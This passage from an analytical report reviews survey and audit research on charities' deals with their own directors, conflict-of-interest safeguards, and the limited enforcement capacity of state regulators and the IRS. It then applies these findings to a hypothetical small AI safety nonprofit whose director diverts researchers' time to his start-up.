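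The true figures may well be higher. Three-quarters of the charities that reported no such deals did not require directors to disclose their interests in the charity's suppliers, so the chief executives may not have known about the deals. The question also did not cover transfers in the other direction, so a charity that sold a dataset to its founder's company, or lent it engineers as OpenAI did to Tesla, could truthfully have answered no.

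Of the charities that bought from directors, 74% said they had paid the market price and 51% said they had paid less (some had done both in different deals). Under 2% said they had paid more. If these answers are accurate, fewer than one charity in 200 overall overpaid a director.

This is the least reliable number in the survey, because chief executives were judging their own charities' deals, some of which were with directors who set the executives' pay. Ostrower warns that the answers probably overstate discounts and understate high prices.

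The safeguards varied greatly with size:

| Charities that bought from directors | Spending under $100,000 | Spending over $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| Paid below the market price | 58% | 24% |
| Other directors approved the deals in advance | 90% | 66% |
| Had a written conflict-of-interest policy | 30% | 97% |
| Required directors to disclose their financial interests | 18% | 96% |

Nearly all the largest charities had a conflict-of-interest policy, but about a third did not report that other directors approved transactions in advance. The National Rifle Association had the same problem. At small charities, directors usually voted before a purchase, but often had no written rules or duty to disclose financial interests, so they might approve it without knowing that another director owned part of the supplier. Among charities in the $2 million to $10 million range, where many AI safety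 groups fall, 85% had a policy and 67% required disclosure.

In 2004 the Senate Finance Committee suggested limits on charities' deals with their own directors. Opponents replied that small and rural charities depend on cheap goods and services from directors. The survey supports the claim that small charities get discounts, but rural charities were no more likely than urban ones to trade with directors. Of the charities that did trade with directors, 45% said a ban would be at least somewhat difficult, including 17% that said it would be very difficult.

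Dan Prives, a specialist in nonprofit finance, objected that nearly 85% of the charities in the survey spent less than $2 million a year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Board Study Slanted Too Much Toward Smaller Charities* (2007). That is a good reason not to apply the 21% figure to a large organisation. But most American charities are small, and Ostrower weighted the replies to reflect that and also reported results by size. The survey's age is a bigger problem, because the IRS has since added governance questions to Form 990, which may have led more charities to adopt policies.

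### Which practices go with fewer losses

Since 2008, charities filing Form 990 have had to state whether they discovered a significant "diversion" of their assets during the year, meaning theft or other unauthorised use worth more than 5% of the charity's receipts, 5% of its assets or $250,000. In *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations*, Harris, Petrovits and Yetman (2015) matched each of 764 reports of diversion from 2008 to 2012 with a charity of similar size, in the same field and year, that had reported none. They then estimated how eleven features of a charity's governance and funding related to its risk of diversion, after allowing for differences such as age and growth.

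| Practice | Charities with a diversion | Matched charities | Reduction in odds, other factors equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owes money to holders of municipal bonds | 6% | 10% | 32% |
| Receives government grants | 46% | 33% | 31% |
| Has an outside audit | 52% | 67% | 30% |
| Keeps management in-house | 86% | 92% | 29% |
| Has a conflict-of-interest policy | 66% | 76% | 18% |
| Gives the board Form 990 before filing it | 73% | 80% | 17% |
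| Holds gifts with donor restrictions | 40% | 51% | 13% |
| Has an audit committee | 51% | 64% | No clear link |
| Has a whistleblower policy | 45% | 53% | No clear link |

The paper reports larger reductions of 38% for bonds and grants and about 35% for audits and in-house management. Those figures appear to be the coefficients of its logistic model read as percentages. A coefficient of −0.35 multiplies the odds by e^−0.35, or about 0.70, a reduction of 30%. The last column of the table gives the converted figures.

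The audit result is fairly convincing because it appears both in the simple comparison and after the adjustments. The government grant result is much less convincing. Charities with diversions were more likely to receive grants, and the link reversed only after the researchers adjusted for how many types of income each charity had. Government grants are one of those types, so the estimate depends heavily on that adjustment.

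The remaining two practices are the most relevant to insider deals: the share of independent directors, and the absence of family or business ties among a charity's leaders. Neither had a clear link with diversions when the model included all eleven practices. Ties among leaders did have a clear link when the researchers counted only each charity's first diversion, so the evidence on them is mixed.

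These findings don't prove that an audit prevents theft. Careful managers may hire auditors and also restrict access to the chequebook, so an audit may appear to prevent theft that their other precautions prevented. The charities also described their own practices, and some may not follow their written policies.

A diversion enters the data only if somebody finds it and the charity reports it. Harris and colleagues argue that this makes their results conservative, because well-governed charities should detect and report more of their losses. This dependence on detection and reporting may also explain the weak result for whistleblower policies, which could prevent some thefts while exposing others. Harris and colleagues cite Holtfreter (2008), a study of 128 frauds in which victims with an anonymous hotline tended to lose less money.

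The reports were often incomplete. Only 319 of the 764 gave an amount, which averaged $1.5 million, and 38% did not identify who was responsible. The researchers discarded another 53 because the charity had ticked the box by mistake, usually after an ordinary sale or transfer of property.

The study's main limitation for insider deals is that it covers only "unauthorised" diversions. If a board knowingly approves a purchase from its founder's company at twice the market price, the charity has authorised the payment and would probably not report a diversion. AmeriDebt's payments to DebtWorks might not have counted either. The study is therefore much better evidence about embezzlement than about bad contracts that a friendly board has signed.

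### How many people the states employ

When a charity's board approves a bad contract, it is up to regulators, mainly state attorneys general, to act. Lott, Boris and colleagues (2016), in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, surveyed the offices that oversee charities in 2013 and 2014. The 48 states and territories that gave staff numbers had about 355 staff in total, including accountants, investigators and support staff. Of these jurisdictions, 31% had less than one full-time post for this work, and only 19% had ten or more.

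State resources have shown little sign of growth since then. Atkins, Goldman and colleagues (2025), in *Charitable Oversight*, write that these resources "largely remain static" while the number of charities rises. They are state and federal charity regulators, so they have an interest in larger budgets, but the number of charities has grown. The IRS granted exemptions to more than 300,000 new ones from 2020 to 2023.

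The *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* counts 1,596,231 organisations under section 501(c)(3). If the states still employ about 355 people to oversee charities, each is responsible for roughly 4,500 of them. Someone who worked 1,800 hours a year only on oversight could devote about 24 minutes a year to each charity.

The offices also handle abuses other than insider deals. In interviews with 39 of them, 62% named fundraising abuses as a common area of enforcement, and 36% named governance. Only about a third of attorneys general had to be notified when a charity sold major assets. A safety nonprofit that has three large donors and doesn't solicit the public is unlikely to attract complaints about its fundraising, and its donors may never learn of a deal they would want to report.

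Lott and colleagues did not count enforcement actions, so their survey cannot show how likely a state is to act. Public cases are a poor guide, because offices settle many matters by letter or private agreement. Urban Institute's *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?*, a later analysis of the same survey, suggests that offices with more staff may do more enforcement. It also lacks data on how much enforcement offices do.

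Delaware's review of OpenAI, in which the state used its own investment bank, was exceptional. An office with less than one full-time employee could not review a dispute over a $500,000 dataset in the same way.

### How often the IRS examines a charity

The IRS has more staff, but it oversees about 1.9 million exempt organisations. *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026), by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), reports that the unit overseeing these organisations grew from 550 employees in fiscal year 2021 to 868 in 2025. But the unit completed 15% fewer examinations in 2025 than in 2021, partly because it had to train new staff. The 2025 headcount includes people who had already agreed to leave. The wider division, which also covers pension plans and government bodies, lost about 32% of its staff.

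IRS examinations of the three main annual returns for tax-exempt organizations rose 33% in 2025, according to *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026) by Fox Rothschild, a law firm that advises clients on tax disputes. But they had fallen 35% the year before. Compounding the firm's yearly percentages shows that the IRS examined only about a third as many of these returns in 2025 as in 2016. The firm also suggests that the administration is focusing on left-leaning groups and political opponents. If so, the extra examinations may have little to do with insider deals.

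MinistryWatch, which monitors Christian charities, reports that the IRS carried out around 7,000 examinations in 2024, including those of retirement plans and government entities. Even if all of them had been of exempt organisations, the IRS would have examined fewer than one in 250 such organisations. The odds vary because the IRS uses data and outside referrals to choose which organisations to examine. A small research group with a tidy return would probably be less likely than average to be examined.

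The IRS also does lighter reviews of particular items on a return, called compliance checks. It completed 13,349 of these in 2021 and 4,622 in 2025. TIGTA says the remaining cases will go to the four employees still doing this work.

It is harder to tell how often the IRS uses section 4958, the tax on excess benefits, because TIGTA counts revocations but not these taxes. Examinations led to 44 revocations in 2025, down from 94 in 2021, while almost 57,000 organisations lost their exemptions automatically in 2025 for failing to file returns for three years. The 44 revocations are a poor guide to the number of section 4958 cases, because the IRS can tax an insider without revoking the charity's exemption.

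The IRS also screens new applicants lightly. In 2025 it closed 137,543 applications and related requests from section 501(c)(3) organisations and rejected only 117, although another 15,513 ended in other ways, such as withdrawal. Many small charities apply on a short form that the agency introduced in 2014. A study by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, found that 26% to 46% of organisations approved on that form between 2015 and 2019 did not qualify (cited in Atkins and colleagues).

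### What this means for a small AI nonprofit

Suppose an AI safety nonprofit has $4 million in yearly receipts, $3 million in assets and 15 employees. Its director asks two researchers, who each cost $300,000 a year, to spend half their time for four months on his start-up's model. The nonprofit has given the start-up $100,000 of labour.

An auditor would check whether the nonprofit had paid the researchers correctly and recorded their salaries, and it had done both. The loss is also too small to report under Form 990's question about diversions. The thresholds for this nonprofit would be $200,000 based on its receipts, $150,000 based on its assets, and the fixed $250,000. Even if the loss were larger, the director might say that he had authorised the work.

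Unpublished research is harder still to trace. American accounting rules generally treat research spending as a cost in the year it occurs, so a dataset that took $1 million in salaries to build may not appear on the balance sheet. If the start-up copies it, the accounts don't change. An audit may still protect such a nonprofit's bank account, but the 30% reduction associated with audits is weak evidence that one would protect its most valuable assets.

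Conflict policies and advance approval by the board are easier to adapt. A policy could treat staff time, chips and early access to results as transactions, and require the board to approve them before an insider's company receives any. The nonprofit would then need records of outside work and of who had copied private data. Neither Ostrower nor Harris and colleagues tested the effect of such records, so the case for them is based on reasoning and has no statistical support from these studies.

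Funders could also ask for the records. Restricted gifts are modestly linked to fewer diversions, but a donor who pays for a particular dataset has good reason to ask who holds copies. Donors who give general support, as Open Philanthropy did to OpenAI and Epoch, have less reason to ask about any one project.

The board has to be willing to use this information. Ostrower found that 70% of charities had difficulty recruiting directors. Boards that emphasised friendship with existing members when recruiting were less active in every role she measured except fundraising. Where the chief executive had a vote on the board, the charity was less likely to have a conflict policy, and the board was less active in financial oversight. These are also correlations, but they are relevant to AI safety, where founders often sit on their own boards and few people are qualified to be directors.

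Colleagues would probably notice the missing researchers before an auditor or a regulator did. A hotline might help them report it, but in a group of 15 the director could easily guess who had called. The report would have to go to someone he could not dismiss, such as an independent director or a major funder.
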